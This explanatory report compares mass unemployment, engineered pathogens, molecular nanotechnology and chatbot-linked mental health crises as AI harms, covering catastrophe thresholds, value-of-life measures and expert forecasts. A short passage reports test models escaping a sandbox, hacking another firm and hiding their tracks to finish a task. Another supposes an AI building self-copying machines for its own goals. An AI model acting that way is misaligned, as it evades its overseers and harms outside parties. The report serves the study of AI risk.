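# Mass Unemployment, Engineered Pathogens, Nanotechnology and Mental Health Crises: Comparing Catastrophic Harms from AI

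## The four harms and how AI could cause them

People who ask how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could affect human welfare often name four large harms together: mass unemployment, engineered pathogens, molecular nanotechnology and mental health crises. Unemployment and mental health crises are conditions that people experience, while pathogens and molecular machines are things that a person or an AI system would first have to make, and they do no harm until they escape or are released. The molecular machines do not exist and may not be possible. Comparing the four requires defining each term and explaining how AI could contribute to each harm.

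### What each term covers

Mass unemployment is a rise in the unemployment rate of at least ten percentage points that lasts for years. In a country with a labour force of 100 million, a rise from 5% to 15% would put ten million more people out of work. AI could cause this if insurers, law firms and call centres all bought AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) within a few years of one another. Each firm would cut staff for ordinary commercial reasons. The people who lost their jobs would look for other office work, but the firms that might have hired them would have bought the same agents.

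An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing microbe or virus that someone has altered or built to be more contagious or deadly. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a scenario from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which people create a novel pathogen in a laboratory and deliver it to chosen locations, infecting large populations in several places at once. The early steps of such work can look a lot like medical research. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to enhance mutations in chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus.

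Molecular nanotechnology consists of hypothetical machines that build objects, possibly including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. It differs from the nanotechnology in today's computer chips and sunscreens. It could be catastrophic because the machines might copy themselves. If one machine could make a second in an hour out of common materials, and each copy did the same, there would be about 17 million of them after a day. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea in the 1980s, described an extreme case, "grey goo", in which machines copy themselves uncontrollably and consume the living world. In the modern version, an AI system far better at chemistry than any human designs the first machine, gets a laboratory to make it, and uses the copies for a purpose that nobody gave it.

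A mental health crisis is an episode of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), mania (days of racing energy and little sleep), suicidality or severe dependence. At population scale, the term means a measurable rise in such episodes. Suppose someone spends every night for a week discussing a private theory of physics with a chatbot, which agrees with each new step. The user stops sleeping and comes to believe in a secret mission, and the family calls an ambulance. One such case would not be visible in national statistics. But Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If using it caused a crisis in one of every 100,000 weekly users each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be more than 12,000 crises a year.

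### Tool, product or actor

AI plays quite different roles in these scenarios. In RAND's, a person intends the harm and uses AI as a tool to make it easier. The software may be working exactly as designed. Grey and Segerie (2025) class such cases as misuse in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. In their view, the danger is that AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

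AI can cause mass unemployment and mental health crises without anyone intending harm. In both cases it is an ordinary product, and the harm adds up over many normal uses, most of which leave the customer satisfied. Grey and Segerie call this kind of risk systemic and include mass unemployment in it. An older survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), identifies competition as a driver. A company that would rather keep its staff may automate anyway because its rivals will. Mental health crises fit the product role less neatly, since one long conversation can do the damage by itself, but they still arise from normal use of something people like. Unlike in the tool role, where a developer can refuse a request for help with a virus, a developer can't prevent mass unemployment by refusing a request, because no single request causes it.

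AI might also cause harm by pursuing goals its makers did not choose, a fault usually called misalignment. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes a small example from the summer of 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing escaped a sealed environment and reached the open internet, where about 700 agents hacked into another AI firm, Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks, all to complete the test. People had set the final goal, but nobody had asked for or wanted the break-in. The testers had also deliberately removed safeguards to see how far the models could go. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply over whether such behaviour could lead to a calamity. Some thought it likely without adequate safeguards, while others found the scenario vague and far-fetched.

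The actor role is one route to an engineered pathogen and the main modern route to the kind of nanotechnology in question, which no human team knows how to build. Pathogens therefore appear under two roles, which need different defences. For example, screening customers does not stop an AI system that acts without a customer. Real cases may not fit neatly into one role. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a virus is a tool, but the same skill would also be dangerous in a system that no terrorist controlled.

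### What AI can do in December 2026

How plausible each role is depends on what current systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes successfully half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time they take a human expert. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update puts the time horizon of the best models at about a human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

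An AI system with a week-long time horizon may still be unable to do an employee's work for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons. The human times used to measure the horizon come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve working with other people, and success in them is hard to score. Newer results support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks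 from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though it still describes humans as central to the work. Anthropic's models have improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years. AI's own contribution to research could account for about 80% of that speed-up, according to a METR estimate cited in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

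The research loop matters most for the actor role, which assumes AI systems far more capable than today's. For unemployment, the open question is whether AI that can do checkable tasks can also do whole jobs. Today's chatbots could cause a mental health crisis with the users they already have.

### Where the four sit among other dangers

Experts did not draw up this list of four harms. *The AI risk repository* (2024), by Peter Slattery and colleagues, collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. Saeri, Graham and colleagues then asked 272 specialists to rate those categories for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Engineered pathogens belong to the category for weapons and cyberattacks, and job loss to one on inequality. Emotional dependence on chatbots falls under overreliance, which also covers trusting AI too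 much in a medical emergency. Nanotechnology has no category of its own. The specialists rated the concentration of power in a few hands, which is not one of the four harms, about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks.

How harms are grouped into categories affects what we can conclude from such ratings. A rater who gives "weapons and cyberattacks" a high score may have been thinking of power grids rather than pathogens, and we can learn little about psychosis from a score for overreliance. Journalists' lists differ again. The scenarios in the Los Angeles Times are nuclear war, bioweapons, runaway AI and a takeover of the internet, which leaves out mass unemployment, nanotechnology and mental health crises. A ranking of the four harms in this report could also omit one that turns out worse than all of them.

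### Expected loss, base rates and welfare models

ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that Saeri and colleagues cite, advises organisations to rank risks by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size if it happens. The base rate, or how often an event happens without AI, matters because pandemics, recessions and psychotic episodes all occurred before chatbots existed, and AI is responsible only for the harm it adds.

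| | Chance this year, with AI | Base rate (chance without AI) | Deaths if it happens | Expected loss | Part that AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1% | 0.8% | 100,000 | 1,000 deaths | 200 deaths |
| Hazard B | 50% | 10% | 1,000 | 500 deaths | 400 deaths |

Hazard A has the larger expected loss, but most of that loss would occur even without AI, so someone assessing AI's effect on the world should worry more about B. Someone with money to spend on saving lives may still do better to spend it on A, because deaths that AI did not cause are equally worth preventing.

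Some harms have hardly any record from which to take a base rate. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about dangers without historical precedent, such as misaligned AI, than about those with some track record, such as cybercrime. Self-copying molecular machines have never existed, so estimates of their probability have to come from arguments about physics and engineering rather than from counting past cases. The lack of past cases does not make the probability zero.

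Hazards can also cause losses other than deaths. Suppose hazard B would also put 50,000 people out of work for a year. At a 50% chance, that is an expected 25,000 years of unemployment, and adding those to B's 500 expected deaths requires an exchange rate between the two. If one death counts the same as 100 years of unemployment, the lost work equals 250 deaths, and B's total of 750 is still below A's 1,000. If one death counts the same as 25 years, the lost work equals 1,000 deaths, and B's total of 1,500 is above A's. A welfare model does this addition formally, putting gains and losses in people's wellbeing on one scale so that policies can be compared. The exchange rate it uses is a judgement about what matters to people, which data on AI cannot supply. The model is useful because it makes that judgement explicit, so critics can change the rate and see whether the ranking changes.

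### Arguments as chains of premises

The probabilities in the table were invented. The best way to estimate real ones for events that have not happened is to break the story into premises and test each of them. The argument for mass unemployment has four premises. AI must be able to do most of the work in a large number of jobs. Employers must find AI cheaper than people, even after paying for errors and supervision. They must then cut staff rather than use the savings to produce more with the same staff. Finally, the people who lose their jobs must fail to find others for years. If any of these premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. METR's time horizons are evidence for only part of the first premise.

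The probability that the whole scenario comes true is the product of the probabilities of its premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Four premises at 50% each give about 6%, and four at 90% give about 66%. It is easy to forget to assume the earlier premises, and this usually makes the danger look too small. A sceptic who makes this mistake can make nearly any disaster seem unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. For example, if AI can do most office work more cheaply than people, displaced workers are more likely to stay jobless than conditions in 2026 would suggest.

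Each of the other arguments has its own weak point. The pathogen argument depends largely on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary sources such as web search, and on whether help on a screen carries over to laboratory work. The nanotechnology argument may fail at its first premise, that such machines are physically possible. The mental health episodes are not in doubt, but people who are already becoming ill may turn to chatbots, in which case the illness leads to the long conversations rather than the conversations causing the illness.

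Showing that a premise is false rules out only the route to a harm that depends on it. If AI turned out to give terrorists no useful help with viruses, we would still know little about whether a future system might design one for its own reasons. That route needs a separate argument with its own premises, and any probability it has adds to the total probability of the harm.

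## What makes a harm catastrophic, and how unlike harms are compared

A probability of catastrophe means little unless it is clear how bad an event must be to count as one. Researchers set a catastrophe threshold, the number of deaths or amount of damage above which they count a harm as catastrophic. Thresholds for AI range from 50 deaths to human extinction, and an event can pass most of them through financial damage alone.

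### The thresholds in use

Saeri and colleagues asked specialists to rate each risk on a five-level scale. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses two other thresholds. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The larger is a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. The estimated probability depends heavily on the threshold. The institute's median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and the larger a 1% to 5% chance, depending on how fast AI advances. Other studies cover only human extinction.

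Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if an advanced model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York first set its threshold at 100 or more people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment lowered this to more than 50 and kept the property threshold at $1 billion. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

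Only one of these definitions sets an exchange rate between lives and money. It comes from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that one market there covers an AI disaster that does $1 billion in damage, with each death counted as $10 million. That rate is close to the value of a statistical life (VSL), which US agencies use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. The table applies the $10 million rate to all the thresholds.

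| Threshold | Deaths needed | Money needed | The same money in deaths, at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold market | 100 | $1 billion | 100 |
| California and New York laws | more than 50, including serious injuries | more than $1 billion | 100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | 10,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | 10,000 |
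| Forecasting Research Institute, larger event | about 800 million | no money route | none |
| Human extinction | about 8 billion | no money route | none |

On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a harm qualifies if it kills a million people or causes financial losses equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is a hundred times lower. For the institute's smaller event, the financial threshold is the higher one. It is $100 billion, which is 200 times the $500 million value of the 50 deaths that would also qualify.

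### How a threshold can decide a ranking

If AI put ten million people out of work in a country with a labour force of 100 million, and each of them had earned $50,000 a year, they would lose $500 billion in pay in the first year. That is five times the $100 billion threshold, even if nobody died. An engineered pathogen that killed 900,000 people would still fall short of the threshold for deaths, though it would probably qualify because of the disruption to business. The choice of threshold can change the ranking even if AI does the same things. With a threshold of 50 deaths, a small release of a pathogen would qualify at once, while a wave of layoffs would still have to reach $100 billion in losses.

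During testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophic harm from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. At $10 billion, the financial threshold would have been a thousand times easier to meet than the one for deaths. The level below, "severe", still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels.

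The scale has ten columns for different kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none for joblessness or mental distress. A specialist thinking about unemployment would probably have used the financial loss column, and one thinking about psychosis the physical harm column, which would miss most of the suffering. Saeri and colleagues concede that the columns may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares the top level with a million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

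They also mention a bias that would lower the scores for economic harms, because people may find it easier to picture an attack reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change doing so. The survey cannot separate this from the effect of the low financial threshold, so a high or low score for unemployment is weak evidence of how much people would suffer from it.

### The value of a statistical life

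The $10 million figure comes from what people pay for small cuts in the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a risk of one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million, though none of them has put a price on a particular person's life.

Economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck give the exact definition, as Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, set it out. A person has wealth *w* and a probability *p* of dying. The wealth brings a utility (a measure of wellbeing) of *u(w)* if the person lives, and *v(w)* if the person dies and the wealth goes to others. Expected utility is therefore (1 − *p*)*u(w)* + *p* *v(w)*. The VSL is the rate at which the person could trade wealth for a lower risk and end up with the same expected utility:

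VSL = [*u(w)* − *v(w)*] / [(1 − *p*)*u′(w)* + *p* *v′(w)*]

The numerator is the utility lost by dying and the denominator is the utility of one more dollar, so the result is in dollars.

Researchers estimate the VSL mostly from people's choices about risk, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. Martin and Pindyck report estimates of 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7, which gives $11.2 million for the United States in 2017. Studies of car airbags and of married couples' jobs produced estimates of roughly $9 million to $13 million, but one based on soldiers' decisions to re-enlist found only $3 million to $4 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the department's 2025 figure, $100 billion equals about 7,000 deaths, which makes the survey's money threshold about 140 times lower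 than its deaths threshold. Even at the soldiers' figure, the lowest of these, the money threshold is 30 to 40 times lower.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) works badly for large risks. If someone pays $100 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, their VSL is $10 million, which implies that they would pay $5 million to remove a one in two risk. Most people do not have $5 million, though most would give up nearly everything they own. Multiplying the VSL by a whole population is also unreliable. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of US output at its present level. A country cannot spend that much to save itself, so the figure does not show how much it should spend.

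Martin and Pindyck get around part of this problem by converting deaths into a loss of consumption. Their formula includes risk aversion (η), which is how much more a loss hurts the poorer one already is. With η at 2 and a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption, an event that kills a share φ of the population is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by

1 − 1/(1 + 7φ)

If 5% of people die, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, the equivalent cut in consumption is 26%, which seems plausible. But if everyone dies, φ is 1 and the formula gives 87.5%, which would make extinction no worse than everyone living on an eighth of their present consumption. Martin and Pindyck apply their model to pandemics that kill a few per cent of people, and this result is a good reason not to apply it to much higher death rates.

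The VSL has other problems even for small risks. Richer people pay more for safety, so using each country's own figure would make a death in Malawi count for less than one in Norway. The VSL also treats every death alike, whether the person had five years left or fifty, and it leaves out the harm of illness, fear and unemployment.

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of rules on fine particles and ozone, as GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports. The agency considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Uncertainty is a real problem, but leaving out the dollar value does not solve it. A regulator that counts the cost to power companies in dollars but omits the deaths values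 those deaths at zero in the comparison.

### Healthy years and satisfied years

Health researchers compare death and illness using the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people live with an illness, after multiplying each year of illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). A woman who dies at 40 and could have expected 45 more years adds 45 DALYs to the total. A man who spends two years with an illness weighted at 0.6 adds 1.2.

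DALYs account for age and illness, which the VSL ignores. They measure the harm from pathogens well and the harm from psychosis fairly well. But they count no harm to a person who loses a job and stays healthy, or to a parent whose son becomes convinced that a chatbot is a god, unless the parent also falls ill.

The life-satisfaction-year, or WELLBY, is a broader measure. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is a one-point change for one person for one year. In principle, the unit covers anything that makes people more or less satisfied, including work, grief and loneliness. But it relies on people's own ratings. One person's 7 may be another's 5, and people who have got used to a bad situation may rate it higher than they would have beforehand.

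To count deaths in WELLBYs, we also need a neutral point, the score at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not living. Researchers disagree about where it lies. Suppose a person with a satisfaction of 7 dies with 40 years left. If the neutral point is 0, the loss is (7 − 0) × 40 = 280 WELLBYs. If it is 2, the loss is 200, and if it is 5, the loss is 80. If being unemployed lowers satisfaction by one point, this death therefore equals 280, 200 or 80 years of unemployment. A neutral point of 5 also has the disturbing implication that the early death of someone who would have stayed at 4 counts as a gain.

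### What the word "severity" mixes together

Severity depends on deaths, suffering among survivors, duration and reversibility, and a harm can be extreme in one of these and mild in another. Martin and Pindyck note that the 1918 flu had very little effect on survivors' consumption. A long depression may kill far fewer people but leave tens of millions of survivors worse off. Which of the two ranks as worse depends on whether the scale measures deaths or lost income.

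DALYs and WELLBYs both multiply a harm by how long it lasts, so ten million people out of work for one year give the same total as one million out of work for ten. But ten years out of work could be more than ten times as bad for a person as one year, since people lose skills and contacts, or less, since they adapt. Multiplying by time assumes that these effects cancel out.

A harm is reversible if a society can get back to where it was. Reversibility differs from duration because a harm can last a long time and still be reversible. For example, a government can, at least in principle, end a ten-year slump. Nobody can recall a virus once it has spread around the world, although vaccines and immunity may make it less dangerous. A swarm of self-copying machines might be impossible to stop, and extinction is permanent.

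A reversible harm also gives people a chance to learn, which they would not have if the first disaster killed everybody. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, early disasters reduce the later risk, and an estimate of the damage from a single event would leave out that effect.

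### Hard cases

Few people today would list the 1957–58 flu among the great disasters of the twentieth century, though Martin and Pindyck estimate that it killed 1.1 million people. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted it among four pandemics in the past century that killed more than a million, along with the Hong Kong flu of 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID. The 1957 flu's toll just clears the threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, but is less than a seven-hundredth of the Forecasting Research Institute's larger threshold. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a million deaths is about six days' worth. The world population was also much smaller in 1957, and the same share of people today would be about three million. A fixed number of deaths therefore becomes an easier threshold to reach as the population grows.

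The opposite problem arises with ten years of 20% unemployment in which the state replaces all lost income. Suppose the labour force is 100 million and the unemployment rate was 5% before. Then 15 million more people are out of work for ten years, which is 150 million person-years. If AI does their old jobs equally well, the economy produces as much as before, and there may be no financial loss. The unemployment need not kill anyone or make anyone ill, so the VSL and DALYs could both give zero. But if each year without work lowers life satisfaction by one point even when the income continues, the loss is 150 million WELLBYs. That equals about 540,000 deaths of people like the one in the WELLBY example if the neutral point is 0, and nearly 1.9 million if it is 5. Whether this decade is worse than a million deaths therefore depends on which neutral point is used.

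The final example is a hypothetical chatbot that raises the suicide rate of its billion users by 5%. If the rate was 9 per 100,000 a year before, near the world average, the chatbot would cause 4,500 extra deaths a year. Valued at $10 million each, these deaths would come to $45 billion a year and pass $100 billion in the third year, but they would take more than two centuries to reach a million. They would never count as catastrophic under California's law, which requires a single incident. They might also go unnoticed, because a 5% rise spread over many countries is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the rate.

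### Can a slow, spread-out harm be a catastrophe?

On one view, a slow harm can be catastrophic, because what matters is how much people lose in total. Losing a job is no easier when other people lose theirs at different times. Air pollution kills people one at a time, and regulators have long treated those deaths as worth preventing. A slow harm can also be hard to reverse. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their labour. If AI replaced that labour, strikes would lose their force, and people who had been out of work for a decade might have little left to bargain with.

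The other answer is that a catastrophe overwhelms a society's ability to respond, which slow harms rarely do. A hospital that can treat 50 patients a week for a year cannot treat 2,600 in one day. When a harm unfolds over ten years, people can retrain, governments can change the law, and companies can fix their products. People who take this view also worry that adding up small losses makes the word "catastrophe" meaningless. A $100 billion loss could mean that each person on Earth loses $12.50, which is a nuisance.

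The first answer is better for choosing which harms to prevent, provided it accounts for how the loss is spread across people. Suddenness matters mostly because it causes further harm, such as the deaths of patients who could not get a hospital bed, and those deaths belong in the total anyway. The $12.50 example is a fair objection to adding up dollars but a much weaker one to adding up wellbeing, because taking $12.50 from everyone does far less damage than taking $100,000 from each of a million people, though both come to $100 billion.

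## What expert panels forecast for each harm

Most harms from AI have too few past cases to estimate from, so researchers ask panels of experts how likely a harm is to pass the threshold for a catastrophe. Four surveys, two recent and two older, address the harms compared here, but none covers all four. Their estimates range from less than 0.1% to 30%, partly because the questions were so different.

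### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The most detailed recent survey, by Saeri and colleagues, used the Delphi method. Experts answered anonymously, then saw the spread of answers and the written reasons, and could revise their own answers. Anonymity should stop people deferring to famous colleagues, and the repeat rounds should clear up disagreements that come only from misreading a question. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

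To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others joined through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Weapons and cyberattacks were rated by 84 people, inequality and unemployment by 66, and overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, by 111.

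For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving it a 20% chance. They did this for two scenarios, "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new protections against AI, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The published figures are averages across all the experts who rated each risk.

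The experts put the average chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% under business as usual (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but doesn't measure the accuracy of their forecasts. They gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe with mitigations. The figure without mitigations was presumably higher, since the experts expected mitigations to make all 24 risks less severe. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and none fell below 5% even with mitigations.

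With mitigations, only one percentage point separates weapons and cyberattacks from inequality and unemployment. That difference means very little, because fewer than 90 people rated each harm and the interval around the business-as-usual figure for weapons extends six points either way. The two groups of raters may also have imagined quite different policies, because the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague. They worried that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would mean little even to specialists and would bias answers towards that figure.

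Each expert also picked up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them for the next five years, and could choose risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance ranked 8th, though it ranked only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked striking risks from outside their own field, or that they were worried about something the severity scale didn't capture. The second explanation is quite plausible for mental health.

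### No place for psychosis or nanotechnology

The researchers say in their supplementary files that they wanted a scale that would work for physical, financial, psychological and societal harm. But the finished scale has no column for mental distress, so psychosis and dependence could count only through the deaths and injuries they caused, or, on a very broad reading, as toxic content.

Reaching the top level through deaths would be very hard, because it requires more than a million of them. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 3.6 million people worldwide would die by suicide over five years without any contribution from AI. To add another million, AI would have to raise the worldwide rate by about 28% for all five years. If ten million people lost touch with reality and then recovered, the physical harm would still be rated far below "catastrophic".

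Some experts raised mental health in their written comments, but under different categories. One gave a 10% chance of severe harm from loss of human agency, partly because suicides might rise among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Another, commenting on competitive dynamics, cited the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT and argued that companies compete to keep users talking. A third mentioned "LLM psychosis" (delusions linked to chatbots) as an example of false information. The overreliance rating therefore leaves out some of the experts' concern about mental health. It also covers unrelated problems, such as lawyers filing court papers with invented citations.

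Neither the definitions of the 24 risks nor the published comments mention nanotechnology. The weapons category lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with high-yield explosives and autonomous weapons. An expert who feared self-copying machines could have counted them as a new weapon, but there is no sign that anyone did. Nobody asked the experts about such machines, so we can't infer that they thought them impossible.

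### Why 21% is not the chance of an engineered pandemic

The 21% covers financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as mass death. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that where several types of harm were possible, the experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore count as a catastrophe if it caused losses that large. The press has sometimes read the figure as a forecast of mass death. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions.

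Some experts also seem to have added up losses over the whole five years. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already pass the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion by the end of the period. Counted this way, ordinary cybercrime might be enough to qualify as catastrophic. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. Not all of that crime involves AI. Most of the experts can't have read the scale this way, or the average would have been far above 21%, but even a few who did would have raised it noticeably.

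Engineered pathogens are also split between two categories, so the study has no number for them alone. Saeri and colleagues note that a biological weapon made with AI's help would plausibly belong under both weapons and "dangerous capabilities", which got 21.5%. Adding the two figures would count the same pandemic twice. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining any of the figures, because the categories overlap and one disaster may trigger another.

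The 11% forecast for unemployment has a similar fault. One of the experts pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well for most people. A million people is about 0.6% of the American labour force, whereas mass unemployment would put about 17 million more Americans out of work for years. The category also covers rising inequality and worse working conditions for people who keep their jobs. The forecast is therefore compatible with almost any chance of mass unemployment below 11%.

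Commenting on a post by Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, people may be associating AI with dangers that already existed, because AI is now part of almost everything. The experts gave no probabilities for a world without AI, so we can't tell from their answers how much risk AI adds. One expert wrote that environmental risk was already severe before AI, and the estimate for environmental harm was 12% with mitigations, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks.

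### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question about the larger of the institute's two events, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

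The institute asked for separate answers for two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers and little more. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
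| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters gave much the same reason, that fast progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. Combining the two scenarios into a single estimate requires deciding how likely each is. Assuming nothing in between, the chance by 2100 is 6% if they are equally likely and 3.6% if rapid progress has only a 20% chance. By late 2026 the best agents could finish about a week of software work without help, which is already hard to reconcile with AI being only an assistant but is far from matching the best humans at everything.

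The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a disaster without AI is hard to imagine. Grilo raised a similar point about the Delphi study.

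These forecasts cover AI as a whole, so the medians don't show how much engineered pathogens, swarms of molecular machines and wars between AI-run armies each contribute. Mass unemployment and mental health crises could hardly reach the threshold of about 800 million deaths. The experts were more specific about the institute's smaller event, which requires at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

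### Two older surveys that named the dangers separately

For a forecast about nanotechnology we have to go back to 2008. That July, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked for the chance of various disasters before 2100, and distinguished weapons based on molecular nanotechnology from accidents with it. These are the median answers for the dangers that matter here, with superintelligent AI for comparison:

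| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the participants' median estimates, engineered pandemics are slightly more likely than nanotechnology weapons to kill a million people, equally likely to kill a billion, and much less likely to cause human extinction. The medians imply that a nanotechnology attack that killed at least a million people would have about a one in five chance of killing everyone, compared with one in fifteen for a pandemic. The participants probably thought that a virus tends to run out of people to infect, while self-copying weapons might have no such limit.

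The questionnaire is weak evidence about the real danger. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take such catastrophes seriously, and few of them can have been experts on every danger it covered. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The respondents were also guessing about machines that nobody had built, and nobody has built them in the 18 years since. The questionnaire does show that people who studied such risks once ranked nanotechnology alongside engineered pandemics. The newer surveys omit nanotechnology, which reflects a change in what researchers think is worth asking about.

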